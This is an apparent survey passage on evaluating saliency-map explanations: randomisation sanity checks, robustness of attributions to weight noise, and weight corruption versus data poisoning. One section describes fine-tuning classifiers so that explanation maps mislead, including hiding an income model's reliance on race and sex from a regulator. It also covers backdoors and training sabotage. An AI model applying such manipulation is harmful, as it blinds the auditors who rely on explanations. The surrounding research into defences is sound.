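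Gradients in deep ReLU networks are fairly close to pure noise because they fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs, an effect called gradient shattering. Suppose that a stable pattern accounts for 20% of the variance in a gradient map and shattering noise for the other 80%. If new weights replace the noise but leave the pattern unchanged, the correlation between the old and new maps falls from 1 to 0.2. For a smooth method that shows the same pattern without noise, the correlation stays at 1. The noisy method would do far better on the test, although the meaningful part of both methods' maps stayed the same.

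Noise of this kind only lowers similarity, so it can explain why a poor method passes the test, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay so similar.

### Why a faithful map should keep some of its structure

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomised network as

f(x, θ_R) = g(φ(x), θ_R)

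where φ is the trained lower part, g the upper part, and θ_R the random weights. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing built on top of φ can respond to it either. A faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, which keeps the two maps somewhat similar. Only a less faithful map, for example a noisier one, could score better.

High scores can persist too. A random layer multiplies the values it receives by random weights. Suppose that it receives m_L large values and m_S small ones, and that every large value is at least K times any small one. If the large values contribute a positive total to a unit, the probability that the small ones contribute even more is at most

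(1/π) × arctan(√(m_S / m_L) / K)

With K = 10 and equal numbers of large and small values, the probability is 3.2%. With nine times as many small values, it is 9.3%. Image regions that strongly activate the last trained layer therefore tend to dominate what the random layers compute. The proof covers only a single unit, but estimates from the activations of three ImageNet networks also gave fairly low probabilities.

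The result applies to the size of the contributions but not their sign, because random weights are negative half the time. Absolute scores should therefore change less under randomisation than signed ones, as they did for Integrated Gradients on Inception v3.

To illustrate the argument, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. They computed LRP maps for three photographs before and after randomisation. In both cases, the outline of a fish, a man's face and hat, and a golf ball and flagstick stood out, while the surface of a lake and the grass were unimportant. These uniform areas already had little weight in maps of the activations at layer 12, which suggests that the trained lower layers were responsible for the pattern.

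This experiment can't rule out that LRP itself was responsible. It used a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues proved that rules which pass back only positive contributions lose information about the upper layers. Five of the critique's six authors also co-wrote the 2015 paper on LRP, one of the methods that had done badly in the test. The argument about ignored pixels holds regardless, but it doesn't establish how similar the maps should be, because few pixels have exactly no effect on a real network.

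Skip connections carry a copy of a block's input past its weights, so they can preserve information about what is relevant, as well as what is irrelevant, when those weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found, again for three images, that the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after were clearly correlated. When they randomised a layer in the last block, the part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed. The part that came through the new weights changed a lot, but it was weaker, so the complete map looked much the same.

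They approximate the network near the input as a sum, A(x, θ_R) + B(x), in which only A depends on the random weights. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, the explanation of B must remain in the map after randomisation. A completely new map would be misleading, because much of the network's output is unchanged.

This objection applies mainly to independent randomisation, which leaves the output layer intact. A cascade randomises the output layer first. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that this first step reduced the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. The lower layers still detect the same features, but the class scores no longer reflect what the network learned about the classes.

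### The conflict with occlusion tests

An occlusion test changes the image instead of the weights. If a map gives its highest scores to the regions that matter, hiding those regions should quickly lower the network's confidence. Binder and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet images. For each map, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one by one, with patches from a blurred copy of the image.

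Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but did worse than them in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the randomisation test doesn't measure the quality of explanations.

The occlusion test is also imperfect, because blurred patches produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and other ways of hiding a region can give different results. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the test at least examines the trained network people will use, rather than a randomised one that nobody would use.

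The two results are also compatible. In a photograph with one main object, most of the evidence for the predicted class lies on that object, and so do many of the strong edges that Guided Backpropagation highlights. Blurring removes this kind of detail. A map could therefore do well in the occlusion test by finding the object, even if it looked the same for every class. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would have shown how well edges alone do in the test.

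### When the right map is the same for a random network

On some tasks, a trained network and a random one should have similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use MNIST as the simplest case. Each image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps may therefore match because of the task rather than the method.

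They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test, so the effect of the weights has to be separated from the effect of the task. Their revised measure for an image x is

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

where S is the explanation method, M_t a network trained on task t, M′ a random network, and P(t | x) the probability that the image belongs to task t. The original test considers only ordinary tasks such as recognising digits. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks for which they know what a correct map should highlight:

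- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, the Guided Backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random one.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that the network had to identify.
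- They placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. After fine-tuning, the maps of both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph. The maps of a random network and of the same ResNet-18 before fine-tuning highlighted both.

The espresso experiment is the most informative because it also compares two trained networks that differ only in fine-tuning. But its evidence consists of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores over a large set of images.

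These results disprove the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. They are consistent with the finding that its maps hardly depend on the last layers, since training or fine-tuning on a new task can also change the early layers. They also don't help someone explain a digit classifier. If the maps of a trained and a random network look the same on that task, they give no information about what the training achieved, whatever the reason for the match.

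Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass it on suitable tasks. They suggest using artificial tasks with known answers to find out which method works best for a given task.

### Signs and scaling

Dropping the signs of the values in the maps can also change the result. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop Integrated Gradients. The note reports that Integrated Gradients fails cascading randomisation if the test uses absolute values but passes if it keeps the signs.

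Whether to keep the signs in a map or take absolute values depends on what the signs mean. In an Integrated Gradients map, the sign is part of the explanation, whereas in a plain gradient map it shows only whether a higher pixel value would raise or lower the score. Hedström and colleagues therefore keep the signs for Integrated Gradients and LRP, but use absolute values for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

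The other decision is how to put maps on a common scale. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values, so a single pixel could determine the scale of the entire map. If the largest score in a map rises from 10 to 100, the scaled value of every other pixel falls to a tenth of what it was. Binder and colleagues divided by the root mean square instead. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels with a root mean square of 1, the same rise reduces the other values by only about 9%.

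### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues call the test the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) and propose two revised versions. Two of the four researchers also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, so their support for that critique isn't independent.

They first randomised the network from the input towards the output instead of in the usual order, which destroys the learned features at once. The similarity of the maps then fell faster for every method, and the differences between methods shrank. Even the maps from Guided Backpropagation and from an LRP version that passes back only positive contributions changed clearly, though they had barely changed in the usual order.

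But randomising the layers in this order doesn't show whether the maps depend on the later layers, which is what cascading from the output tests. Nie and colleagues had already shown that Guided Backpropagation depends on the early convolutional layers, so its maps should change when those layers are randomised first.

Smooth MPRT deals with the noise problem by averaging before it compares. It adds N different samples of random noise η_i to the input, computes a map for each, and compares the average maps:

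ρ( (1/N) Σ Φ(x + η_i, f), (1/N) Σ Φ(x + η_i, f̂_l) )

Here Φ is the explanation method, f the trained network, f̂_l the network randomised up to layer l, and ρ the similarity score, in this case SSIM. Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 samples and found that the results changed little beyond 50.

On ImageNet, averaging strongly raised the similarity scores of the gradient methods but barely changed those of Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only LRP. This is what Binder and colleagues would predict if noise had helped the gradient methods. However, the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging over 50 samples removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

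Averaging over noisy inputs requires 50 times as many maps, and the averaged map isn't the one a user would see. For the plain gradient, this averaging is nearly the same as SmoothGrad, so the test in effect evaluates a different method.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It measures how complex a map is before and after randomising the entire network, and reports the relative increase:

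(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ(e) = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here e is the original map, ê the map of the random network, and p_i the share of pixels whose scores fall into the i-th of 100 bins. A map's entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same score and high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The measure is based on the assumption that a faithful map becomes less informative once randomisation has destroyed what the network learned. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. A method that always outputs noise should get about zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation.

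Hedström and colleagues applied the test to ten explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of a completely random map. Random noise ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below noise. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues had concluded.

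The entropy depends only on the pixels' scores, not their positions. A map with scores (0, 0, 2, 1) has the same entropy as one with scores (2, 1, 0, 0), so Efficient MPRT would measure no change between them even though the highlighted pixels are on opposite sides of the image. The rank correlation between these two maps is −0.89.

This may also explain the good result for Guided Backpropagation. Its maps leave out much of the background on a trained network but approximately rebuild the whole image on a random one, which can easily raise the entropy. Gradient maps are noisy from the start and have less room to become more complex. If so, Guided Backpropagation scores well on the new test because of the same image recovery that made it fail the old one.

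To judge the tests, Hedström and colleagues disturbed either the inputs or the weights, multiplying the weights by random noise. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance and different results after a severe one. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for four groups of explanation methods in each setting. The table gives averages of the published scores.

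| Test | Small networks (MNIST and Fashion MNIST) | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | 0.600 | 0.623 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.614 | 0.635 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.668 | 0.625 |

The original test was not the best of the three in any of the 16 comparisons, but it beat each revised version in four. Efficient MPRT's advantage comes almost entirely from the small networks. On ImageNet, all three tests are about equally reliable, and their scores are far from the ideal of 1.

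### Rejecting a method and ranking methods

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to compare methods. Used this way, it rejects very few methods. Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of those methods pass, including Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector would still fail, since it never uses the network.

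A rejection is more useful if it specifies which layers the method failed on and which question it shouldn't be used to answer. Guided Backpropagation maps of VGG-16 stay the same when the last layer is randomised, although that layer determines how the network turns its features into class scores. This is a good reason not to use the method to explain why a network chose one class over another. Nie and colleagues also explained mathematically why the maps don't depend on the class in a random network, so the case doesn't rest on a similarity threshold alone. The result is not a reason to reject the method for finding which parts of an image the early layers respond to.

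Ranking explanation methods by similarity scores alone is of little value. If the similarity between explanations before and after randomisation is 0.1 for one method and 0.3 for another, the first method may depend more on the weights, but noise could also produce the lower score. A method that produced pure noise would rank near the top. The order can also change with the treatment of signs and the version of the test.

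A fair comparison would require knowing how much each map should change. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) uses the change in the network's prediction as the reference. The method removes random groups of weights, such as whole convolutional channels, and records how much the network's confidence and the explanation map change each time. It then estimates how strongly each group affects the prediction and the map, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates. A high correlation means the weights that matter most for the prediction also matter most for the map.

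Under this measure, a map of freshly drawn noise is expected to score no better than a useless explanation. The map changes just as much whichever weights are removed, so its expected correlation is zero.

Tan used 100 images per dataset and 10,000 random removals per layer. On a small MNIST network, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.32 and Guided Backpropagation 0.29, compared with 0.14 for Grad-CAM. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Guided Backpropagation fell by 0.27 to almost zero, while DeepLIFT stayed above 0.1. On a traffic-sign network, Guided Backpropagation scored somewhat higher than on CIFAR-10, but still lower than Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the task here too.

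Even the best of these correlations are low, which may be partly due to the measure. Removing whole channels can make a network behave very differently from normal, and the method works poorly on fully connected layers because their units are so closely linked.

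## Can small weight changes alter explanations while predictions hold?

A weight change can reverse an explanation's feature ranking without changing the prediction. For example, if the weights of the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7), the output for the input (1, 1) is still 1. The gradient map is the pair of weights, so the top-ranked feature changes from feature 1 to feature 2. Gradient times input gives the same scores as the gradient map for this input, so its ranking also reverses.

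The output stays the same because the two errors cancel: −0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0. In general, adding a vector a to the weights of a linear model changes the gradient map by a, but changes the output by aᵀx, which depends only on the part of a that points along the input x. For the input (2, 1) the errors no longer cancel, and the output falls from 1.6 to 1.3. But if the two features were equal in every real input, for instance because the same measurement was recorded twice, no test of the predictions on real data would reveal the change.

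### Random noise in a linear model

Random errors also tend to cancel in the output but not in the gradient map. Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an MNIST digit, and a weight vector of length 1. Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight moves the gradient map by about 28% of its length, because the noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.

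The output is ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. The noise typically changes the output by 0.01‖x‖, so when cos θ is 0.5, the relative change is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The map's relative change is 14 times as large.

Even so, the new map looks much like the old one, though pixels with similar scores may swap ranks. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so the cosine similarity between the two maps is about 1/√(1 + 0.28²) = 0.96.

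The ratio of 14 is √784 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. For an input unrelated to the weights, cos θ is typically around 1/28, so the output and the map change by similar proportions. The output is much steadier than the map only when the input matches the weights well.

This calculation is only illustrative. In a deep network, the gradient combines the weights of many layers and depends on which ReLUs are active, so noise can change it more abruptly. The comparison also depends on how strictly one defines an unchanged prediction. The 2% refers to the numerical output. The predicted class changes only if the output crosses a threshold, and accuracy changes only if this happens for enough inputs. Comparing a finely graded map with a class label therefore tends to make the map look more fragile.

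### Explanations that remove features

Removal-based explanation methods take features out of the input, record how the output changes, and combine the results into a score for each feature. They use no gradients. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Because a network needs a complete input, the method must replace the removed features with a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the whole dataset, or values that are plausible given the remaining features.

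For these methods, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how much a model change can alter the explanation. Let f be the original model, f′ the changed one, and φ the list of scores for d features. Then

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d × ‖f − f′‖∞

where ‖f − f′‖∞ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input. The factor 2√d applies to leave-one-out, Shapley values and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every combination of features equal weight. For RISE, which averages the output over all combinations that include a feature, the factor is √d.

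If the outputs never differ by more than ε, their averages over the filled-in values can't differ by more than ε either. Each leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf score is an average of differences between two such averaged outputs, so it changes by at most 2ε. With d scores, the vector of changes has a Euclidean length of at most 2√d × ε.

In the opening example, leave-one-out with a baseline of zero gives the scores (0.6, 0.4) before the weight change and (0.3, 0.7) after it, the same reversal as in the gradient map. This is possible because the two models disagree on inputs with a feature removed. At (1, 0), the output falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The largest difference on the inputs that the method uses is 0.3, so the theorem limits the change in scores to 0.85, and the actual change is 0.42. To protect the explanation, the models must agree on inputs with a feature removed as well as on the complete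 input, which ordinary accuracy tests don't check.

If the gaps left by removed features are filled with plausible values, two models need to agree only on realistic inputs for their explanations to be similar. Lin and colleagues compared two classifiers with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data in which the first two features were always equal, so the classifiers agreed on every realistic input. Their Shapley values were almost the same when the gaps held plausible values, but could differ greatly with the other two ways of filling them. The advantage of plausible values shrank as the two features became less correlated. Plausible values are also harder to estimate, and they can make the explanation more sensitive to changes in the input.

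Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. For an image divided into 196 patches, a change of up to 0.01 in the predicted probability allows the scores to move by 0.28, although the Shapley values for a probability can't add up to more than 1. The theorem also starts from the change in the model's outputs, so anyone applying it to weight noise must first find out how far the noise moves those outputs. Lin and colleagues still infer that explanations should stay similar when developers compress a model accurately, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits.

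If the errors vary between inputs with different features removed, an explanation's error also depends on how the method averages outputs. With ten features and independent errors of typical size ε, a leave-one-out score, which uses two outputs, has a typical error of 1.4ε. A Banzhaf value uses 1,024 outputs and has a typical error of only 0.06ε. Lin and colleagues, using a different measure, also found Banzhaf values the most robust within a broad class of methods. Errors in a real corrupted network are unlikely to be independent, so the practical benefit is probably smaller.

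The theorem doesn't cover gradient maps, and no similar limit exists for them. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable changes its output by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 1. Two models can therefore give nearly the same output everywhere and still have very different gradient maps.

### Weight noise and feature-effect plots

Feature-effect plots show how a model's output depends on a feature across a whole dataset. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to a series of values in every record and shows the average output at each value. A conditional dependence plot averages only over records in which the feature is already close to the value being plotted. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot averages the slope of the output with respect to the feature and adds up these averages along the feature's range.

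Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* that a partial dependence plot can't change by more than the model's largest change in output. Their bound for accumulated local effects (ALE) depends instead on the largest change in slope, multiplied by the distance along the feature's range.

Baniecki and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights of three-layer networks, one layer after another, starting at the output. They used six datasets, most of them financial or medical, and repeated the procedure 20 times. In many cases, ALE changed significantly less than the other two kinds of plot. They concluded that ALE had failed the parameter randomisation test in these cases, because the noise had changed the models drastically. They also varied the noise level and recorded the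 accuracy after each layer, and found the same pattern where the noise was strong enough to lower accuracy.

ALE changed less even though it has the weaker guarantee, which is possible because a bound limits only the worst case. Adding up the slopes may also cancel much of the noise. In the ripple example, the slope changes by up to 1, but the accumulated effect changes by at most 0.002.

These sweeps are weak evidence about whether small noise can change explanations while predictions hold. Their clearest result is the opposite case, where explanations change too little after predictions have deteriorated. The plots also summarise whole datasets, so they don't show how stable the map for a single image would be.

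### What averaging over noisy networks suggests

NoiseGrad, which averages explanation maps over randomly perturbed copies of a network, gives indirect evidence about moderate noise. Bykov and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The photographs were unrelated to the digits, so a good map should highlight the area around the digit. The recommended noise levels changed a typical weight in these networks by 20% to 40% but reduced accuracy only slightly.

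The table compares four kinds of map for 256 images and a small ResNet. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image instead of the weights.

| Map | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to input noise | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| Both kinds of noise | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

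Localisation is the share of the box around the digit that the highest-scoring pixels cover, and a random map would score 0.25. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of randomly chosen pixels and the effect of blacking them out. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. Sparseness is high when a few pixels hold most of the score.

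NoiseGrad improved on the plain gradient on every measure except sparseness. The gain in faithfulness was small relative to the spread of about 0.15 between images, but the reduction in sensitivity was much larger.

A linear model could not show such an improvement, because the noise factors average 1 and the average map would converge on the original. In the linear example, averaging ten noisy copies would reduce the error in the map from 28% to about 9%, still slightly worse than the original. The gains in deep networks therefore suggest that the original gradient map contains fluctuations that depend on the exact weights, while nearby networks share a steadier pattern. If so, a low similarity between one noisy map and the original makes the damage look worse than it is, because part of the difference comes from fluctuations already in the original.

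Bykov and colleagues propose as a further reason that the noise moves the decision boundary close to the image in some copies of the network. The gradient is steeper near the boundary, so these copies would contribute a stronger signal to the average.

Across the architectures tested, map quality generally rose with the noise until accuracy had fallen about 5% of the way from its original level to chance, then declined as the noise grew further. In the example images, the maps became noisy once the networks could no longer classify. This fits the idea that the maps keep a common pattern under moderate noise, as long as the predictions stay mostly intact.

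But the scores in the table describe the average map, not the individual maps. Ten nearly identical maps could produce a good average, and so could ten rather different maps with one element in common. Bykov and colleagues also took absolute values before scoring, so their results don't show whether the signs survive.

### Weight changes designed to mislead

A directed change can do far more to an explanation than blur it. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with the loss

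L = L_C + λ L_F

Here L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which preserves the predictions. L_F is a penalty that falls as the explanation maps become more misleading, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Three penalties make the maps uninformative. The first measures the distance between each map and a fixed pattern, such as the border of the image. The second penalises high scores on the pixels that originally ranked highest. The third rewards moving the map's centre of mass away from its original position. A fourth penalty makes the maps false by swapping the explanations of two classes, African elephant and fire engine. Training with this penalty used composite pictures containing both objects.

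The manipulation lowered accuracy by about 2%, and top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the top five, by about 1%. With the first penalty, the maps highlighted the edge of the picture even when the object was in the middle, and LRP gave the object low or negative scores. With the fourth, the explanation for an elephant highlighted the fire engine. The explanations were misleading across the whole validation set, and networks trained to mislead one explanation method often misled others.

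Heo and colleagues measured success by counting the images whose maps had changed in the intended way. The centre of mass had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For the exchange of classes, the new elephant map's correlation with the old fire-engine map had to exceed its correlation with the old elephant map by at least 0.5. They set these thresholds empirically, so the success rates depend partly on that choice. But the measure is more specific than a similarity score, which falls whichever way the map changes.

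Heo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict income, and LRP showed that it relied heavily on race and sex. After they manipulated the model, its accuracy was essentially the same, but the explanation no longer revealed this reliance. A regulator who received only the manipulated model and its explanations would have no sign that it was biased.

A linear model shows how an explanation can change while predictions hold. Suppose a corner pixel is zero in every image. Its weight can take any value without affecting predictions, and a large value makes the corner the brightest point in the gradient map. Lin and colleagues cite a similar reason for deep networks, whose gradients are underdetermined. Training fixes the outputs on realistic images but leaves a lot of freedom in how they would change if an image moved in an unrealistic direction.

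Random noise is very unlikely to produce a particular false map, because a random change in millions of weights is almost perpendicular to the direction that lowers L_F. Noise may blur a map, but it doesn't systematically move the highlights to the border.

Grad-CAM passed the parameter randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but Heo and colleagues manipulated its maps. These results are consistent because a method passes the test when its maps depend on the weights, and that dependence allows someone with access to the weights to control the maps.

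Heo and colleagues limited how much accuracy could drop but not how far the weights could move. Their experiments therefore show that explanations can change completely while predictions mostly hold, but they don't show that a small weight change is enough to cause this.

### Guarantees against small weight changes

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) let each weight W vary between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W|, and calculated a range certain to contain every possible value of the input gradient.

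For the linear model with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and γ = 2.5%, the gradient's first entry must lie between 0.585 and 0.615 and the second between 0.39 and 0.41, so the ranking can't reverse. Reversing it would take changes of more than 20%, and the change at the start of this section altered the weights by 50% and 75%. Much smaller changes can reverse the ranking of features with similar scores. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, changes of just over 2% would reverse it.

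In a deep network, the method passes these ranges forwards through the layers to find the possible activations, then backwards to find the possible gradients. If a ReLU might be either on or off, its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The ranges widen quickly because a product of ten weights can rise by 28% if each rises by 2.5%, and when such products are added, the changes don't partly cancel as they do with random noise. The calculation takes about as long as four ordinary runs of the network, but its range is usually wider than the true one.

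An ordinary network tends to fail certification even if its explanations are stable. On small chest X-rays, Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify a normally trained network, even though its explanations held up well against actual attacks. They solved this by adding the total width of the gradient's range to the training loss, which makes the network behave more like a linear function near each training image. At the extreme, this penalty produces a linear classifier.

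They trained small convolutional networks this way, allowing weight changes of 1%, and tested them with changes of up to 2.5%. For the images that passed, no weight change within that range could bring the gradient map close to any of 20 false patterns with a bright square near a corner. This rules out certain misleading maps but still allows smaller changes to the map. The training lowered accuracy by about 3% on the chest X-rays, 5% on pictures of skin conditions and 20% on pictures of blood cells. The method doesn't scale to networks as large as VGG-16, and it can't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are common in image classifiers.

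The guarantee covers every change within the range, whether random or deliberate. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so in a network with many weights some changes will probably exceed the range.

### Random bit flips and the missing measurements

Many bit flips are also too large for a guarantee that covers weight changes of up to 2.5%. In a 32-bit floating-point weight of ordinary size, flipping any of the lowest 18 bits changes the value by less than 1.6%, but flipping the sign bit changes it by 200%, and flipping an exponent bit changes it by at least a factor of two. In the 8-bit format from the first section, flipping even the lowest bit changes a weight of 0.05 by 20%.

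Flipping the sign of one weight can change an explanation without changing the answer. The two-weight classifier from the first section has weights 0.05 and −0.03, and for the input (2, 1) it answers yes with a score of 0.07. Flipping the sign of the second weight raises the score to 0.13. The answer is still yes, but the explanation now shows feature 2 as evidence for yes instead of against it, although a map of absolute values would not show the change.

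It is unclear how often this happens in deep networks. The bit-flip studies described earlier recorded accuracy, perplexity or garbled text, not explanation maps. Tan's study is one of the closest because it measured how maps change when random groups of weights are missing, but removing whole channels from small image classifiers does much coarser damage than a bit flip. NoiseGrad uses moderate random noise but evaluates only the averaged maps. None of these studies directly measures how much explanation maps change under random bit flips or small weight noise in current large models.

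The usual definition of robustness may have contributed to this gap. In their survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define an explanation's robustness by how much it changes when the input changes. They conclude that robustness is not an issue for explanations of a whole model, since these don't depend on any one input. But the plots that Baniecki and colleagues studied explain whole models, and noise in the weights changed them.

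## How corrupting weights differs from poisoning data

The weight changes described so far all start from a trained network. Data poisoning comes earlier: the attacker alters the training data, and the victim's own training then produces harmful weights. If θ stands for the trained weights, corruption replaces them with

θ′ = θ + a

where chance or an attacker picks a. A poisoner replaces the training set D with an altered set D′ and lets training find

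θ′ = argmin_θ Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over all examples (x, y) in D′

An attacker who can write to memory can set the weights to any values, whereas one who poisons the data is limited to weights that training would produce from some dataset.

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts wx, and its nine training examples all have x = 1 and the label 1. Minimising the squared error makes w the average label, which is 1. An attacker with access to memory can set w to −1 directly, but reloading the saved model restores the original value. A poisoner who adds one example with the label −1 moves w only to 0.8, and needs ten such examples to make it negative. Reloading doesn't undo this change because the saved model contains the poisoned weight. Retraining returns w to 1 only if someone removes the bad examples first.

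Large networks are harder to shift in this way. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, write that poisoning attacks on deep networks had so far only caused individual inputs to be misclassified or planted backdoors, because such networks are so flexible. A flexible network can fit a few bad examples and still classify everything else correctly, which limits the general damage but also makes a backdoor hard to notice.

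| | Random weight corruption | Directed weight corruption | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The stored weights, or a fault in the memory | The stored weights, and usually knowledge of the model | The training data |
| Timing | After training | After training | Before or during training |
| Control over the result | Only the kind and amount of damage | Can aim at chosen answers or maps | Indirect, but can tie a chosen answer to a trigger |
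| After reloading a clean copy | Gone | Gone | Gone only if a copy from before the poisoning exists |
| After retraining from scratch | Gone | Gone | Returns if the bad data are still there |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Anything from no change to collapse | Depends on the attacker's aim | Almost unchanged with a backdoor, chance level if all labels are random |
| Detection | Checksums, trusted copies, fixed test inputs | The same | Inspecting the data, searching for triggers |

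### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues used an extreme form of data corruption as a second test of explanation methods. They shuffled the labels of the training set, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, which no longer had anything to do with the images. They did no better than guessing on test images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' explanation maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

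Shuffling the training labels would fail as an attack because any accuracy check would expose it, but it complements randomising weights as a test of explanations. A re-initialised layer contains nothing learned, whereas a network trained on shuffled labels has learned a great deal, but nothing true about which label belongs to which kind of image. If a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and its explanation maps matched those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

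The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps, the signs changed but the digit's shape stayed clearly visible. This was most obvious on MNIST, where the background is zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

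Shuffling the labels gives mostly the same results as the parameter randomisation test, and Yona and Greenfeld's objection to that test applies here too. A network that memorises wrong labels can still use only the digit to make its prediction, so a correct map should highlight the digit. Maps can also differ between two networks trained on correct labels from different random starting weights, so only a larger difference can be attributed to the shuffled labels.

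### Tampering with the randomness of training

An attacker can also leave the data alone and interfere with the random choices that training depends on. Grosse and colleagues did this by deliberately rearranging a network's initial weights, which required neither data nor gradients. A random shuffle would have no effect, because freshly drawn weights are already in random order.

The attack sets the weights of two consecutive layers so that the second outputs only zeros. Suppose the first layer has the weights (−1, −2) for one unit and (2, 1) for the other. For the input (1, 1), the sums are −3 and 3, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 3. If the second layer has the weights (2, −1) and (1, −2), its positive weights multiply the 0 and its negative weights multiply the 3. The sums are then −3 and −6, so the ReLU turns both outputs into zero. The same happens for every input with positive values.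 No gradient passes through these units, so the network can't learn.

A completely blocked network would arouse suspicion, so the attacker leaves a few units working. Grosse and colleagues report that, over 50 random starts per setting, this limited accuracy to about 50% on MNIST (normally above 98%) and slightly more than 50% on Fashion MNIST (normally above 90%). A small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% to 50%. The attacker must leave very few units working, since 10 were enough to learn MNIST with normal accuracy and 12 were enough for Fashion MNIST. A variant that moved a smaller share of the weights gave the attacker much less control over the fully connected networks, which either failed entirely or eventually reached normal accuracy.

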